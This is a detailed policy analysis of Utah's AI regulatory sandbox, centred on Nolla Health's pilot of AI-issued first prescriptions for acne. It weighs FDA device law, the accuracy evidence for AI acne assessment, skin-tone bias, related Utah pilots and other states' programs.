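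The spokesperson's statement leaves Nolla's status unclear, because Nolla's software uses a form and a scan instead of a chatbot. The FDA does not appear to have commented publicly on Nolla's pilot. It is also unclear whether Nolla has clearance or has applied for it, since the FDA publishes the clearances it grants but generally keeps pending applications confidential.

The Office could clear this up by asking Nolla which permits it has and publishing the answer. Doctronic's contract requires that company to show the Office its federal permits on request, and Nolla is also responsible for getting any permits it needs. The Office promises in its FAQ to coordinate with federal partners, but it does not say whether the FDA has looked at Nolla's app.

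For now, the pilots can continue while the FDA stays silent. Public Citizen quotes the article by Gerke and her colleagues, which says "nothing will happen" if the FDA does not act against Doctronic. This is because generally only the federal government can enforce the Act's rules on drugs and devices, so a patient or the Utah Medical Board could not sue under the Act to stop a pilot.

Federal prosecutors usually have five years to bring charges, however, so the government's silence now does not stop a later administration from prosecuting over prescriptions that pharmacies are already filling. That risk is small for a few hundred tubes of cream but larger if Nolla expands to many states on the same legal theory.

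### The argument that this is the states' business

Utah and Doctronic maintain that prescribing is part of the practice of medicine, which the states regulate. *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006) supports this view. In that case, the US Supreme Court stopped the attorney general from using federal drug law to punish Oregon doctors who prescribed lethal drugs under the state's assisted-dying law. The Court assumed that the states would be the main regulators of medical practice.

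But Oregon's prescribers were licensed doctors, so there was no question that their prescriptions came from practitioners. The device law also protects medical practice, but the protection covers only a health-care practitioner's decision to use a *legally marketed* device. It does not cover the use of a device that needed the FDA's permission and never got it.

The argument would also exempt software that reads X-rays, which is part of medical practice too, yet the FDA has long regulated such software. A state decides who may read X-rays, and the FDA decides whether a company may sell the software. Utah can likewise decide whether Nolla may prescribe, but that does not replace the FDA's decision about whether Nolla may sell its software. Gerke, Parikh and Cohen reached a similar conclusion in a passage reproduced in gutsandgrowth's *AI Pilot Prescription Renewal in Utah*, writing that even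 if Utah allows AI to prescribe without a physician's supervision, "federal law would preempt state law".

Critics say the companies need the FDA's permission and may not have it. Utah's assurance that its pilots do not affect the agency's authority does not address that complaint.

### Whether the FDA should review Nolla's app

Whatever the law requires, the FDA could check how accurately Nolla's software diagnoses acne, which Utah's pilot does not require the company to prove beforehand. In 2018, the FDA authorized IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes and makes a diagnosis without a specialist. Its maker tested it on 900 patients at 10 primary care clinics, where it correctly identified about 87% of those with more than mild disease and about 90% of those without it. A similar trial for Nolla could compare the app's diagnoses with those of dermatologists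 who had examined the patients in person.

Bressman doubts that device rules suit modern AI, because one general model can do many jobs and resembles a clinician more than a glucose monitor. That is a good objection for a medical chatbot, but it is less convincing for Nolla because the device rules were built for narrow tools like its app, which examines faces for one disease and chooses from a short list of drugs.

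The main argument against FDA review is that it is slow and expensive. A startup might spend a year or more on a trial and an application before it could sell creams that doctors already prescribe after a brief look at a photograph. Adults can buy a similar retinoid over the counter. For drugs this mild, a small supervised test before full FDA review is reasonable.

Federal law already allows a company to test an unauthorized device on patients if it follows the rules for clinical investigations. When the risk is not significant, the company needs informed consent and an ethics board's approval, but usually not an application to the FDA. It may not promote the device commercially during the study, however, and Nolla has invited the public to subscribe. A formal study would therefore have restricted Nolla's marketing, but it would have given the pilot a much firmer legal basis under federal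 device law.

Under a rule that the FDA issued in December 2024, a drug's manufacturer can also apply to sell it without a prescription to buyers who meet an extra condition, such as passing a screening questionnaire in an app. If a manufacturer won such approval for a tretinoin cream, software could screen buyers for pregnancy and other risks, and its decision would not have to be treated as a doctor's order. The manufacturer would first have to show the FDA that the screening works.

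### If Washington overrides state AI laws

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute by itself. *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, by the law firm Sheppard Mullin, notes that the order does not repeal the states' authority over medical practice, though it could still cause friction.

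An act of Congress could displace state laws, and its effect on Nolla would depend on which ones. If it displaced only laws written for AI, Utah's sandbox might end while the ordinary licensing law stayed in force. Nolla would then lose its regulatory relief and need a clinician to decide every case again. If Congress also barred states from applying licensing laws to software, Nolla would no longer need an agreement with Utah, and the two-physician rule, the drug list and the 24-hour reports could stop being binding.

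Doctronic's contract lets the Office require the parties to amend it if a new law makes part of it unenforceable. If the parties cannot agree on an amendment, the contract ends as of the day the new law took effect.

Section 353(b) and the definition of a device are federal law, so neither kind of override would by itself change them. Even if Congress freed Nolla from every Utah rule, a pharmacist would still need a prescription from a licensed practitioner.

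## How well AI can assess acne

Nolla's public evidence for its software consists of three company-reported figures: more than a million training cases, more than 10,000 test cases, and 96% agreement with clinicians. Al Watan's *AI يعالج البشرة بالصور* (2026), a short Saudi news item, notes that the 96% comes from Nolla's own evaluations and that nobody has verified it independently.

Fadul described the 10,000 cases as pre-launch testing, while Nolla said the 96% came from real-world use, so the two figures may not refer to the same cases. If they do, clinicians rejected about 400 recommendations. Nolla does not appear to have published how serious those disagreements were. It is also unclear who the clinicians were, whether they saw the AI's answer before giving their own, and how many of the patients had dark skin.

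### The study Nolla has registered

Nolla has registered one formal study of its AI. *Evaluation of One-Shot Vision Differential Diagnosis* describes a test of the AIMD.1 system without patients. In the first stage, the AI and 10 to 30 licensed clinicians look at single pictures and list the five most likely diagnoses for each. The study uses 11,500 to 15,000 pictures from 48 groups of diseases. In the second stage, the AI and the clinicians work through conversations with simulated patients. The AI passes that stage if the results rule out that it is more than 5 percentage points less accurate than the clinicians.

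The study tests diagnosis, the most important gap in Nolla's evidence, but it will not show much about the acne app. It is unclear from the registration whether the app uses AIMD.1. Most of the pictures come from Google and Bing searches for the name of a disease, so many are probably clear, typical examples. Only one clinician, who may be a primary care doctor, has to check each label. The researchers also alter the colors and hide facial features, even though redness and the pattern across the face are two of the main clues for telling rosacea from acne. With 100 to 500 pictures per disease group, the accuracy for acne alone would have a margin of error of roughly 4 to 9 percentage points.

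The clinicians' workload is also odd. Each is supposed to review at least 10% of the pictures, or 1,150, in sessions that add up to 60 to 90 minutes. That leaves less than five seconds per picture to rank five diagnoses. One of these numbers is probably a mistake. If neither is, the human benchmark will be very easy to beat.

Nolla Health started the study on 19 March 2026 and expected it to take about six months. The company described it as a step before any validation with real patients. Nolla Derm took its first Utah patients six and a half months after the study started, when copies of the registration still listed the study as enrolling.

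A study of another skin AI, Belle.ai, has a better design. According to FindATrial's *Skin image reference tool to help doctors diagnose skin conditions*, clinicians photograph real patients at a dermatology clinic with a phone, and a committee of experts reviews the AI's diagnosis. The AI succeeds if its first choice matches the experts' diagnosis in more than 80% of cases. This threshold is lower than Utah's 95% target for Nolla, but picking the experts' diagnosis from 2,000 conditions is much harder than writing a prescription that a physician will accept.

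### Telling acne from conditions that resemble it

Rosacea, folliculitis (inflamed hair follicles) and perioral dermatitis (a bumpy rash around the mouth, which steroid creams often trigger) can all look like acne. Researchers studying acne AI have mostly skipped this problem. *Artificial Intelligence in the Assessment and Grading of Acne Vulgaris* (Traini, Palmisano and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 29 studies from 2017 to early 2025, and searched only for studies of patients already diagnosed with acne. Twelve of the studies located or counted spots and 16 graded severity.

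The remaining study is the only one the reviewers classed as detecting whether acne was present. Its software told pictures of skin from pictures of other things 92% of the time, then sorted patches of skin into six kinds of acne spot or normal skin. It had no category for other conditions, so it would have had to label a bump from rosacea as acne or normal skin.

Better evidence comes from AI that covers many skin diseases. In a 2020 study in *Nature Medicine*, Yuan Liu and colleagues at Google tested how well a system identified 26 common conditions, including acne and folliculitis, in 963 cases that patients had sent in for remote diagnosis. The AI's first choice matched the diagnosis of a panel of dermatologists in 66% of cases. Other dermatologists matched the panel in 63%, primary care physicians in 44% and nurse practitioners in 40%.

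*Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (LaGrego, 2026) reported a similar ranking for skin cancer, with a current AI model doing better than less experienced clinicians but worse than experts.

These results make it plausible that good software can recognize rosacea more reliably than a family doctor. They also raise a problem for Utah's benchmark, because the published terms require the two reviewing physicians to have a Utah license but not training in dermatology. When Nolla Health introduced its physician leaders in August, it listed their fields as military, family and emergency medicine, nutrition, toxicology and preventive care. If the AI is better at diagnosis than its reviewers, they may overrule it when it is right and miss some of its errors. Agreement with a dermatologist would be much stronger evidence that the AI is accurate.

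The mix of patients can also hide errors. Suppose 1,000 adults use the app, 900 with acne and 100 with something that looks like it, and the software catches 80 of those 100. If it treats everyone else, 920 people get a prescription and 98% of them have acne, even though the software misdiagnosed one in five of the 100 people without acne.

Most people who download an acne app have already decided they have acne, so the software also has to correct those who are wrong. It probably could, at least some of the time. In an experiment by Google researchers, covered by Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), 2,345 people looked at photos of skin problems and imagined the problems were their own. Those who used an AI tool named the condition more accurately. But Nolla, unlike the maker of an information tool, has a financial incentive to prescribe.

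### Grading severity

Researchers have studied severity far more than diagnosis, but dermatologists do not agree closely on it. In one study that Traini and colleagues reviewed, software graded iPhone photos of Chinese patients with 91% accuracy. Three dermatologists scored 93%, 87% and 75%, averaging 85%. If that is typical, two people who grade independently will rarely agree 95% of the time. Nolla's reviewers can reach 95% more easily, because neighboring grades often call for the same cream.

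Even counting spots is difficult. In the research for *LENS-GRF* (2026), a new grading model, one doctor marked an average of 21.9 spots per photograph and another marked 13.0.

The results for software on phone photographs range widely:

- In 2019, a system tested on 5,972 phone photos from 1,072 patients in several countries got the grade right 68% of the time.
- Another 2019 system, which graded selfies, had a typical error of about half a grade compared with the scores of 11 dermatologists.
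- A 2022 system with 1,572 phone photos reached 85% on the IGA, the scale that Utah uses for Nolla's severity limit.
- AcneDGNet, from 2025, used 2,157 images from phones, ordinary cameras and clinic equipment. It reached 89.5% on the images that represented online care and 89.8% on those from clinics.

The studies used different scales and patients, so their scores are not directly comparable. The scores seem to show steady progress, and one near 90% is about as good as those of the dermatologists above. But an error of half a grade is enough to put a patient with severe acne on the wrong side of Nolla's limit of 3.5.

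A high score on one set of photos may also not carry over to another. Traini and colleagues list two systems that researchers tested on a popular Chinese collection and then on a second one with a different grading scale. One system's accuracy fell from 85% to 59%, and the other's from 86% to 68%. The second collection had only 200 images, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. Still, an app in Utah has to handle new faces, phones and rooms every day. *Interpretable Image-Level Acne Severity Grading via EfficientNet-B0 Transfer Learning and Grad-CAM* (2026) lists lighting, camera color, distance, face angle and even the phone's operating system as known sources of bias for both human graders and software. Nolla's guided scan from five angles should reduce some of this variation.

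Overall accuracy also hides errors on severe acne, because severe cases are rare in most collections. *LENS-GRF* identified only 2 of the 25 people with the highest grade on the scale its developers used. When the researchers gave it the spots that doctors had marked, it identified 5 or 7 of the 25, depending on the doctor. This was one research model tested on a small group, and nothing suggests that Nolla's software does as badly. But if 5 of every 100 patients have severe acne, a program could miss all of them and still score 95%. Nolla should publish its accuracy for severe cases separately, since the hard stop on severe acne depends on identifying them.

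All 29 studies in the review used existing photos, and Traini and colleagues found no clinically validated algorithm. Eczema research shows that a stronger design is feasible. For *Educational Artificial Intelligence Software to Support Assessment of Atopic Dermatitis Severity* (2026), Yamanaka, Pak and colleagues recruited 1,016 patients at 16 Japanese institutions and collected 3,676 phone photos taken under uncontrolled conditions.

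Many of the acne studies used small image models that are several years old, so software built in 2026 may do considerably better. A current model can very likely grade ordinary mild and moderate acne about as well as a typical dermatologist. Nolla could easily show whether its own software does, using data it presumably already has.

### Choosing a treatment

None of the 29 acne studies tested whether software chose a suitable drug. The best recent evidence on treatment decisions in general comes from AMIE, Google's medical AI. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* describes an experiment in which AMIE and 21 primary care physicians managed 100 cases over several visits, with British clinical guidelines as the benchmark. Specialists judged AMIE's plans at least as good as the physicians'. Unlike Nolla's software, which works from a form and a scan, AMIE can hold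 a conversation and look up guidelines.

The lack of direct evidence matters less for choosing a treatment than for diagnosis. Once a patient has the right diagnosis and an accurate grade, the guidelines for mild and moderate acne are simple enough to fit in a table, and the drugs on Nolla's list overlap in what they do. Testers can also check the software's choices without a clinical study by giving it thousands of invented patients and looking for clear mistakes, such as prescribing clindamycin without benzoyl peroxide or a strong retinoid for someone who reports very sensitive skin.

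It would be harder to test whether the software changes treatments at the right time. A patient whose skin is still peeling in week 5 may need a weaker cream, more moisturizer or more time. Utah's two physicians check only the first prescription, but later adjustments may have as much effect on whether the patient's skin clears.

### Accuracy on darker skin

Inflamed spots often look red on pale skin but brown or purple on dark skin, where they may also leave dark marks that last for months. Software trained mainly on pale faces could miss active spots or count old marks as new spots.

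The best-known measurements of this problem come from research on skin cancer. In 2022, Roxana Daneshjou and colleagues tested three AI systems on 656 images of skin growths from patients with a range of skin tones. They scored how well each system separated cancers from harmless growths, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The systems scored between 0.61 and 0.72 on the lightest skin and between 0.50 and 0.57 on the darkest. Further training on the same diverse collection closed the gap, which suggests the main cause was a lack of suitable training examples.

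Human doctors have the same weakness. In a 2024 experiment by Matthew Groh and colleagues, 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care physicians diagnosed skin diseases from photos, and both groups were about 4 percentage points less accurate on dark skin. Help from an AI designed to work equally well on all skin tones made both groups more accurate overall, but it widened the gap between skin tones for primary care physicians. Such an AI can therefore still lead to unequal results if a physician decides when to trust it.

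Researchers disagree about which groups are missing from the acne data. *Deep Learning-Based Acne Severity Classification Using Standardized Facial Images of Japanese Patients* argues that the vast majority of models were trained on Caucasian patients, but Traini and colleagues found that 15 of the 16 studies that reported their subjects' ethnicity used mainly East Asian people. The exception was the 2019 phone study with 68% accuracy, which included patients from South Africa, India, France and China. Black patients are poorly represented by either account. The reviewers expect models trained on East Asian faces to do worse on other groups, which is a reasonable prediction but not a measured result.

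Newer systems can probably narrow the gap, given enough varied training data. It is unclear whether Nolla's has done so. The company built its early practice in Norway, where most people have pale skin, and records skin type in its registered study only "where available".

The Utah pilot is unlikely to settle how well the software assesses acne on dark skin. Black people make up less than 2% of the state's population, so 600 patients who mirrored the state would include about ten Black patients. Nolla would need to test the software separately on a large set of photos of dark skin, which it could do without waiting for new patients.

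### How well doctors treat acne remotely

Much of the doubt about diagnosing acne through a phone applies to human doctors too, so a fair test would compare Nolla's app with a clinician who works from the same photos. Dermatologists seem to assess acne well this way. Dermatology Times covered a pilot study of 69 patients in which dermatologists' assessments from phone photos showed "strong or excellent agreement" with assessments in person. Vishal Patel, one of the researchers, who worked for the company developing the photo platform, called digital photos "equivalent" to an examination. The study supports his claim for measuring acne, but the patients had already been diagnosed, so it could not show how often photos lead to a wrong diagnosis.

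A randomized trial, reported by Alice Watson and colleagues in 2010, also compared treatment results in 151 adults and teenagers with mild to moderate facial acne. Half sent photos and an update to their dermatologist every six weeks, and the other half went to the office. The number of inflamed spots fell by an average of 6.7 in the online group and 9.4 in the office group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Online patients saved time, and the two groups were about equally satisfied.

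This is encouraging for Nolla because the average patient was 28 and had the kind of acne the pilot covers. But the trial was too small to rule out a real advantage for office visits. It also tested follow-up care, in which the online patients had a dermatologist who knew their case, so it supports Nolla's weekly check-ins better than its first prescriptions.

If Nolla still has the records of its older, clinician-reviewed service, it could make the missing comparison by matching those customers with Utah patients of the same age and acne severity. The comparison would be imperfect because the older service shipped custom drugs and cost more, but it would come much closer to isolating the effect of removing the clinician than a comparison with office visits would.

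### The results that would matter in Utah

Trials of acne drugs usually measure success after 12 weeks. A common standard, which the FDA also uses, requires a patient's skin to be clear or almost clear and to have improved by at least two grades. Nolla's first Utah patients cannot reach week 12 before 28 December 2026. The physicians' agreement with a treatment only shows that it looked sensible at the start.

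Utah would also need a comparison group, because acne often improves without effective treatment. In two large trials of trifarotene, a newer retinoid, 29% and 42% of patients who used it met the standard after 12 weeks, compared with 20% and 26% of those who used a cream with no active drug. If 35% of Nolla's patients had clear or almost clear skin in January, that could be a good or a mediocre result, depending on how severe their acne was at the start.

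Someone other than Nolla should grade the acne. If the software overrates the acne in the first scan by chance, the patient will seem to improve even if nothing changes. A dermatologist could grade both sets of photos without knowing which came first. The analysis must also include patients who quit, since those whose skin burns are the most likely to cancel. Watson's trial lost 30 of its 151 patients, and a $4.99 app may well lose more.

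To measure side effects, Nolla should count how many patients had to stop a drug, how many needed a clinician, and how many got dark marks from irritation. A physician who approves tretinoin on day 1 can't know who will still tolerate it on day 20. The weekly check-ins suit this tracking if the app asks every patient the same questions.

Finding missed diagnoses requires an examination by someone who does not rely on the app. A dermatologist could see a random sample of, say, 100 patients in person, including some whom the software turned away. This would be the most expensive check, but Utah would learn the most from it, because a wrong diagnosis can get past every other safeguard in the pilot.

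The app's best chance of a clear advantage is in time to treatment. According to Ostertag, Nolla cites an average wait of 36 days to see a dermatologist in the United States. Starting five weeks earlier is a benefit when the drugs take about three months to work. But many people with mild acne would otherwise see a family doctor or use an ordinary telehealth service, and could start within days or hours. Nolla should ask new patients what they would have done without the app, since those who would have gone untreated would benefit most.

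The state has so far emphasized agreement more than outcomes. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), officials invited the Medical Board to judge the refill pilot by its concordance rates and escalations. For Nolla, Boyd told KSL that the monthly reports include the number of patients and "any outcomes they've observed", so the company may not have to look for any. Nolla's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lets state-vetted auditors receive de-identified data for "statistical validation". They could calculate the share of patients with clear skin after 12 weeks, but only if Nolla records this result for everyone who starts treatment, including those who quit.

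## Utah's other health-care AI pilots and what other states allow

Someone outside Nolla has to make these checks, and Utah announced partners for that work on 5 October, the same day as the acne pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce promised new pilots and "Third-Party Evaluators" in the headline of its release. It also added Tracy Gruber, the head of the state's health department, to the taskforce behind the Pro-Human AI Initiative, which the state started in December 2025.

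In the October package, Nolla, August AI and Expect Fitness each needed a regulatory mitigation agreement, which the Office, the Division and the company sign. The package also included the Office's contracts with University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health, two of the state's largest health systems, to "test tools and report back", as KPCW put it.

### What the two health systems do

That phrase could mean that the two health systems evaluate other companies' software, or that they try it on their own patients. The first reading is more likely because it matches the state's headline, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy writes in its FAQ that "academic health organizations" will help audit the pilots. The FAQ covers five companies' clinical pilots and names neither health system as a participant. The two systems could still do both, but it is unclear whether their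 contracts allow that.

Both systems employ doctors who could judge Nolla's diagnoses, which an auditing firm with a table of severity scores could not do. But Intermountain runs its own online acne service in Utah, so if it evaluates Nolla, it should at least disclose that it is assessing a competitor.

The systems' staff also advise the Office. The State of Utah slides list two University of Utah professors and an Intermountain researcher among its advisers. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Clinical AI Advisory Network*, these advisers review proposals and help set evidence standards, while the Office makes every decision. A university could therefore comment on a plan and later evaluate its results. This is hard to avoid in a state with few large health systems, but different people should do the two jobs.

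In early 2026, the law firm Manatt advised health systems in *Testing the Future of AI* to seek a role in evaluating sandbox products and to ask for the same regulatory flexibility as technology companies. An evaluator that hopes to get its own sandbox agreement may be reluctant to embarrass the Office. The Office could reduce that risk by publishing the contracts and guaranteeing evaluators the right to publish bad results.

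### August AI

August AI makes a health companion app that will renew routine prescriptions. Like Doctronic and Legion Health, it is not allowed to start a drug or change a dose. A physician must review every renewal in the first phase, and the AI may send renewals straight to pharmacists only after it meets the benchmarks in its agreement.

The Office requires each refill company to give pharmacists a direct line to a licensed professional on the company's staff. As with Doctronic, patients get only a limited number of refills before they must see a clinician. The three companies' lists range from roughly 20 to 200 drugs, with Doctronic's near the top, and include no controlled substances. August's full list is in its signed agreement, which the Office posts with the signing date on its page of authorized pilots.

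A third refill pilot is useful mainly for comparison. If all three companies counted disagreements the same way, Utah could see whether one company's software was better or its reviewers were just more lenient. The differences between Doctronic's and Legion's contracts make that comparison difficult.

Having more companies also creates a small new risk that a patient could ask August and Doctronic for the same drug on the same day, before either order shows up in the pharmacy records. An insurer would usually reject the second order as too early, but that check is missing when a patient pays cash. The companies could share recent orders with each other, or the Office could ask them to test for this before the second phase.

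### Expect Fitness

Expect Fitness works on the pelvic floor, the muscles that support the bladder, bowel and uterus. Pregnancy and childbirth can stretch or injure these muscles, and many women leak urine afterwards when they cough or run. Stevens described the pilot as postpartum physical therapy, while ASCO AI in Oncology reported that the program will design individual exercise and care plans for adult women. The second description is broader and would include a 60-year-old who has leaked urine for years.

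The state allows assessments, symptom screening, "conservative" exercises and tools for managing care. Conservative treatment means treatment without surgery, and it works well for stress incontinence. In a 2018 Cochrane review led by Chantale Dumoulin, 56% of women with stress incontinence who trained their pelvic floor muscles reported a cure, compared with 6% of those who did not.

Expect Fitness presumably needs an agreement because assessing a patient and planning treatment for her symptoms is physical therapy, which requires a license in Utah. Selling exercise videos doesn't require a medical license.

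The exercises are low risk, but assessing patients is difficult. An app that relies on answers and video can't feel whether a patient is tightening the right muscles, as a physical therapist can. In a 1991 study by Richard Bump and colleagues, only 23 of 47 women did the exercise properly after brief verbal instruction, and 12 did it in a way that could make leaking worse. Strengthening exercises can also aggravate pelvic pain in women whose muscles are already too tense. The software also has to recognize symptoms that need a doctor, such as blood in the urine or new numbness around the groin.

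Utah's two-physician rule concerns prescriptions, so it does not fit this pilot. The reviewers should include physical therapists trained in pelvic health, because most physicians do not plan these exercises themselves. Daytime access to a physical therapist might also be more useful to these patients than the 24-hour physician consultations the state promises.

The three October pilots differ in how much the software decides:

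| | Nolla Health | August AI | Expect Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Diagnose acne and start a topical drug | Renew existing prescriptions | Assess the pelvic floor and plan exercises |
| Population | Adults with mild or moderate acne | Patients stable on a listed drug | Adult women |
| What the AI may eventually decide alone | Diagnosis and choice of drug | Whether to renew, at the same dose | Care plans, according to Vaidya |
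| Human review at first | Two physicians per prescription | One physician per renewal | Supervised under the Office's general rule; the FAQ does not name the profession |
| Had it begun by 8 October 2026? | Yes | No | No |

### The first agreements and the next candidates

Utah made its first sandbox agreement in December 2024 with ElizaChat, which has a mental wellness app that schools can offer to teenagers. The second, with Dentacor in 2025, covers AI that helps diagnose certain dental conditions, according to National Law Review's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* (2026).

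The dental agreement is somewhat similar to Nolla's. Managed Healthcare Executive described a Utah project, almost certainly Dentacor's, that tests whether dental hygienists using AI can make some diagnoses without a dentist. The AI expands what a less-trained professional may do, but a licensed human still examines the patient's mouth. A nurse could use AI to assess acne in the same way, and such a pilot would have raised fewer legal questions than Nolla's.

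Utah was considering AI-written first prescriptions well before October. Manatt listed them among the state's interests early in the year, along with diagnostic support and specialty care. In March, Boyd mentioned pink eye and urinary tract infections as examples of problems routine enough for AI. Treating such conditions would be a larger step than it seems. For example, a urinary tract infection usually needs an oral antibiotic, which Nolla's AI isn't allowed to prescribe, and a missed kidney infection can put someone in the hospital within days.

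### What the draft law would change

Each of these pilots depends on its own contract. Nonalgorithmic reports that the Office's draft law of 24 November would sort clinical AI into three classes that apply to every company. An "assistive" system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides. A "directive" system follows written instructions approved beforehand, and a provider checks its actions only afterwards. An "integrated autonomous" system can diagnose and order treatment without meaningful review.

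Nolla's software would be assistive in stage 1 and probably integrated autonomous in stage 3. Stage 2 could count as directive or integrated autonomous, but Nolla would need a sandbox agreement either way.

The draft's liability rules would matter more. If a system acts before review, the draft treats everyone who controls it as a health-care provider, and an injured patient could collect the full damages from any one of them. This would help patients if a small company ran out of money. But control includes having the "practical ability" to disable the system, so the rule might cover a supervising physician who can switch the software off. Lawmakers should exempt physicians who don't control how the company builds and tests the product, or few careful doctors will want to supervise these systems.

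Hospitals would also have to record, for every AI tool, the version, the patients it is used on, who may overrule it and who is responsible for its failures. They could not require clinicians to use AI as a condition of employment. University of Utah Health and Intermountain would have to follow these rules for their own tools, whatever their role in the sandbox.

### Sandboxes in other states

Lists of states with comparable programs are unreliable because they mix existing frameworks with ones still being drafted. The law firm Hooper Lundy says Texas, Arizona and Delaware have created sandbox frameworks. Manatt lists Utah, Texas and Delaware, but its own account shows that Delaware was still drafting its law in January 2026.

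Texas has the program most like Utah's. Its AI law, in force since January 2026, lets companies test products without a license or other state authorization they would otherwise need. The state's Department of Information Resources and any agency that regulates the field must approve each test. Tests can last up to 36 months in both states, but companies in Utah must seek approval again after each year.

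In principle, a company could ask Texas for permission to let AI renew or start prescriptions. Applicants must prove that they comply with "applicable federal AI laws", a condition missing from Utah's eligibility list. This condition might force a company to address the question of FDA review openly before treating its first patient. However, the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act is not an AI law, so a company could argue that the condition does not cover it.

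Delaware's planned program is for "agentic" AI, meaning software that carries out tasks on its own. This could include a prescribing app, but a state commission still had to finish the draft and lawmakers had to pass it. Arizona opened a sandbox for financial products in 2018, and Wyoming passed a similar law in 2019. These programs do not help health companies, as Manatt points out, but they probably explain why both states come up in discussions of AI sandboxes.

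Manatt also distinguishes a true sandbox, where companies test in a controlled environment, from a relief program, where they serve the public under relaxed rules. By that definition, Utah and Texas have relief programs. Calling them sandboxes is a little misleading because the word suggests that nobody can get hurt, and Nolla's patients are actually using tretinoin.

In January 2026, Utah called itself the first state to test autonomous AI renewals. Nolla's claim to be the first with initial prescriptions is also advertising, but plausible given how new the Texas program is. Neither claim would be false if another state had allowed renewals since January.

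### States that keep the decision with a human

Most state medical and pharmacy laws assume that a licensed human issues each prescription, as Quarles notes, so an app like Nolla's is usually prohibited even where no law specifically bans it. Nolla's older service could operate in more than 40 states because a clinician made the prescribing decision.

Some states have added limits on clinical AI, particularly in mental health. In August 2025, Illinois barred companies from offering therapy through AI without a licensed professional, and barred therapists from letting AI make therapeutic decisions on its own. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. Nevada also passed restrictions that year. Utah instead gives ElizaChat time to correct such violations.

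Other laws restrict how AI may be described. Since January 2026, Oregon has reserved the title of nurse for humans, and California has barred AI products from implying that they hold a health-care license. These laws would limit how Nolla could advertise an "AI doctor", but would not determine who may prescribe. In December, *States are writing their own playbook* (Horowitz, 2026) listed chatbot disclosures, mental health and ambient scribes (which write notes during a visit) as areas where state rules diverge.

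### Federal programs that resemble Utah's

Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would let AI developers seek waivers of up to ten years from federal rules, including the FDA's approval requirements. That could solve one of Nolla's main legal problems, but the bill made no progress in 2025. A proposal Senator Bill Cassidy released in October 2026 would have Medicare test paying for AI that performs a clinical task on its own. It is only a discussion draft, and few acne patients are on Medicare.

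The FDA has also started its own relief program, TEMPO. It lets up to 40 US manufacturers offer digital health devices without prior FDA authorization to providers in a Medicare program for chronic conditions. TEMPO does not cover acne, so it cannot help Nolla. But it shows that the FDA will let companies treat patients with unauthorized software when it chooses the companies and sets the terms. The agency has not said it will do the same in Utah.

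### Taking the acne app across the state line

Nolla's agreement does not bind pharmacists or licensing boards outside Utah. A Utah patient who tries to fill a stage 2 prescription in Wyoming would need a pharmacist there to accept it under Wyoming's rules. Nolla would need Wyoming's permission to treat that state's residents without a clinician's decision.

Manatt suggests that states with similar programs could recognize each other's approvals. Companies would avoid a separate negotiation in every state, and researchers would have more patients to study, including many more with dark skin than Utah can provide. However, companies would have a reason to apply first in the state with the easiest terms. States could avoid this by sharing the data and the physicians' disagreements while setting their own conditions for when the AI may act without a doctor.

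## Reactions and press coverage

Most public comments on the pilot in its first two months came from Nolla and the state, which both have a stake in its success. Much of the criticism in the news stories that carried these comments was originally about Doctronic's refills.

### Comments on the acne pilot

Luis Wenus, Nolla's chief executive, presented the pilot as a way to reach people who would otherwise go without care. In a statement that Sunil quoted, he recalled growing up "with a doctor in the family" and said millions of people have no such help. ABC News reported that the company wrote in its blog post about closing "the access gap".

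According to TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026), Wenus also said that the adverse effects of the eight drugs on Nolla's list are limited to local irritation and dryness. This claim is too strong if the list includes clindamycin, which carries a rare but serious risk of bowel inflammation.

Zaid Fadul, the company's medical adviser, told KSL that the first 100 patients are "really critically important". He also said that the system "has already been tested out" and the pilot is "just a chance to do it live", which would leave little to learn from the pilot. Zach Boyd, the Office's director, was more careful and said only that the state would try to assess whether the business model could be beneficial.

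Boyd added that members of the Medical Board helped develop the pilot. That is an improvement on the Doctronic agreement, which the Board learned of too late, but Boyd did not say what the members advised or whether they liked the result.

John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, argued that tools like Nolla's should not practice medicine autonomously, according to a Ground News summary reposted by Responsibility2nd. The summary gives his argument only one clause, so it is unclear whether he objected to the pilot's first stage, in which two physicians approve every prescription.

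The launch stories by KSL, ABC News and TechSpot quoted no independent dermatologist, pharmacist or patient. Readers therefore did not hear from the people best placed to judge whether a face scan is enough for a prescription and whether a pharmacy should fill it. Professional associations and patient groups may well have opinions that the reporters did not ask for.

### Comments on AI prescribing in general

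Sunil's article ended with Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania, who said that society had given "something that is not human a medical license". Sunil made clear that Bressman was talking about Doctronic in July, but someone skimming the article could easily think he meant Nolla. The remark arguably fits Nolla better, since its software makes a diagnosis, though neither product legally has a license.

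The AMA's general position allows AI that assists doctors. In *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don’t call it doctor*, the association distinguishes a tool that supports care from the practice of medicine. On another page, *Who can be licensed as a physician?*, the AMA answers "Not AI". Nolla's pilot does not directly violate that policy, because a human physician remains the prescriber of record. Licensing AI much like a doctor, one of the long-term options Utah is studying, would violate it.

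In January, Whyte told Politico that AI without physician input "poses serious risks to patients and physicians alike", Axios reported. The commentary that Stanford Law School republished in March was less critical, calling the refill pilot "a measured step" and crediting it with meaningful safeguards.

Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI said in an interview published on 2 December that the industry's biggest obstacle is a lack of proof that its tools work, rather than policy (Hughes, 2026, *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*). Nolla fits that description, because it has the state's permission but its published accuracy figures all come from the company itself.

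### Waiting times and cost

Nolla Health has marketed its products as a way to avoid the wait for a dermatologist since before the pilot. Its 2025 American launch release used the phrase "Ditch Your Dermatologist's Waitlist" in the headline. Athletech News repeated the company's figures of an average wait of 36 days and up to 50 million Americans a year with acne or similar conditions.

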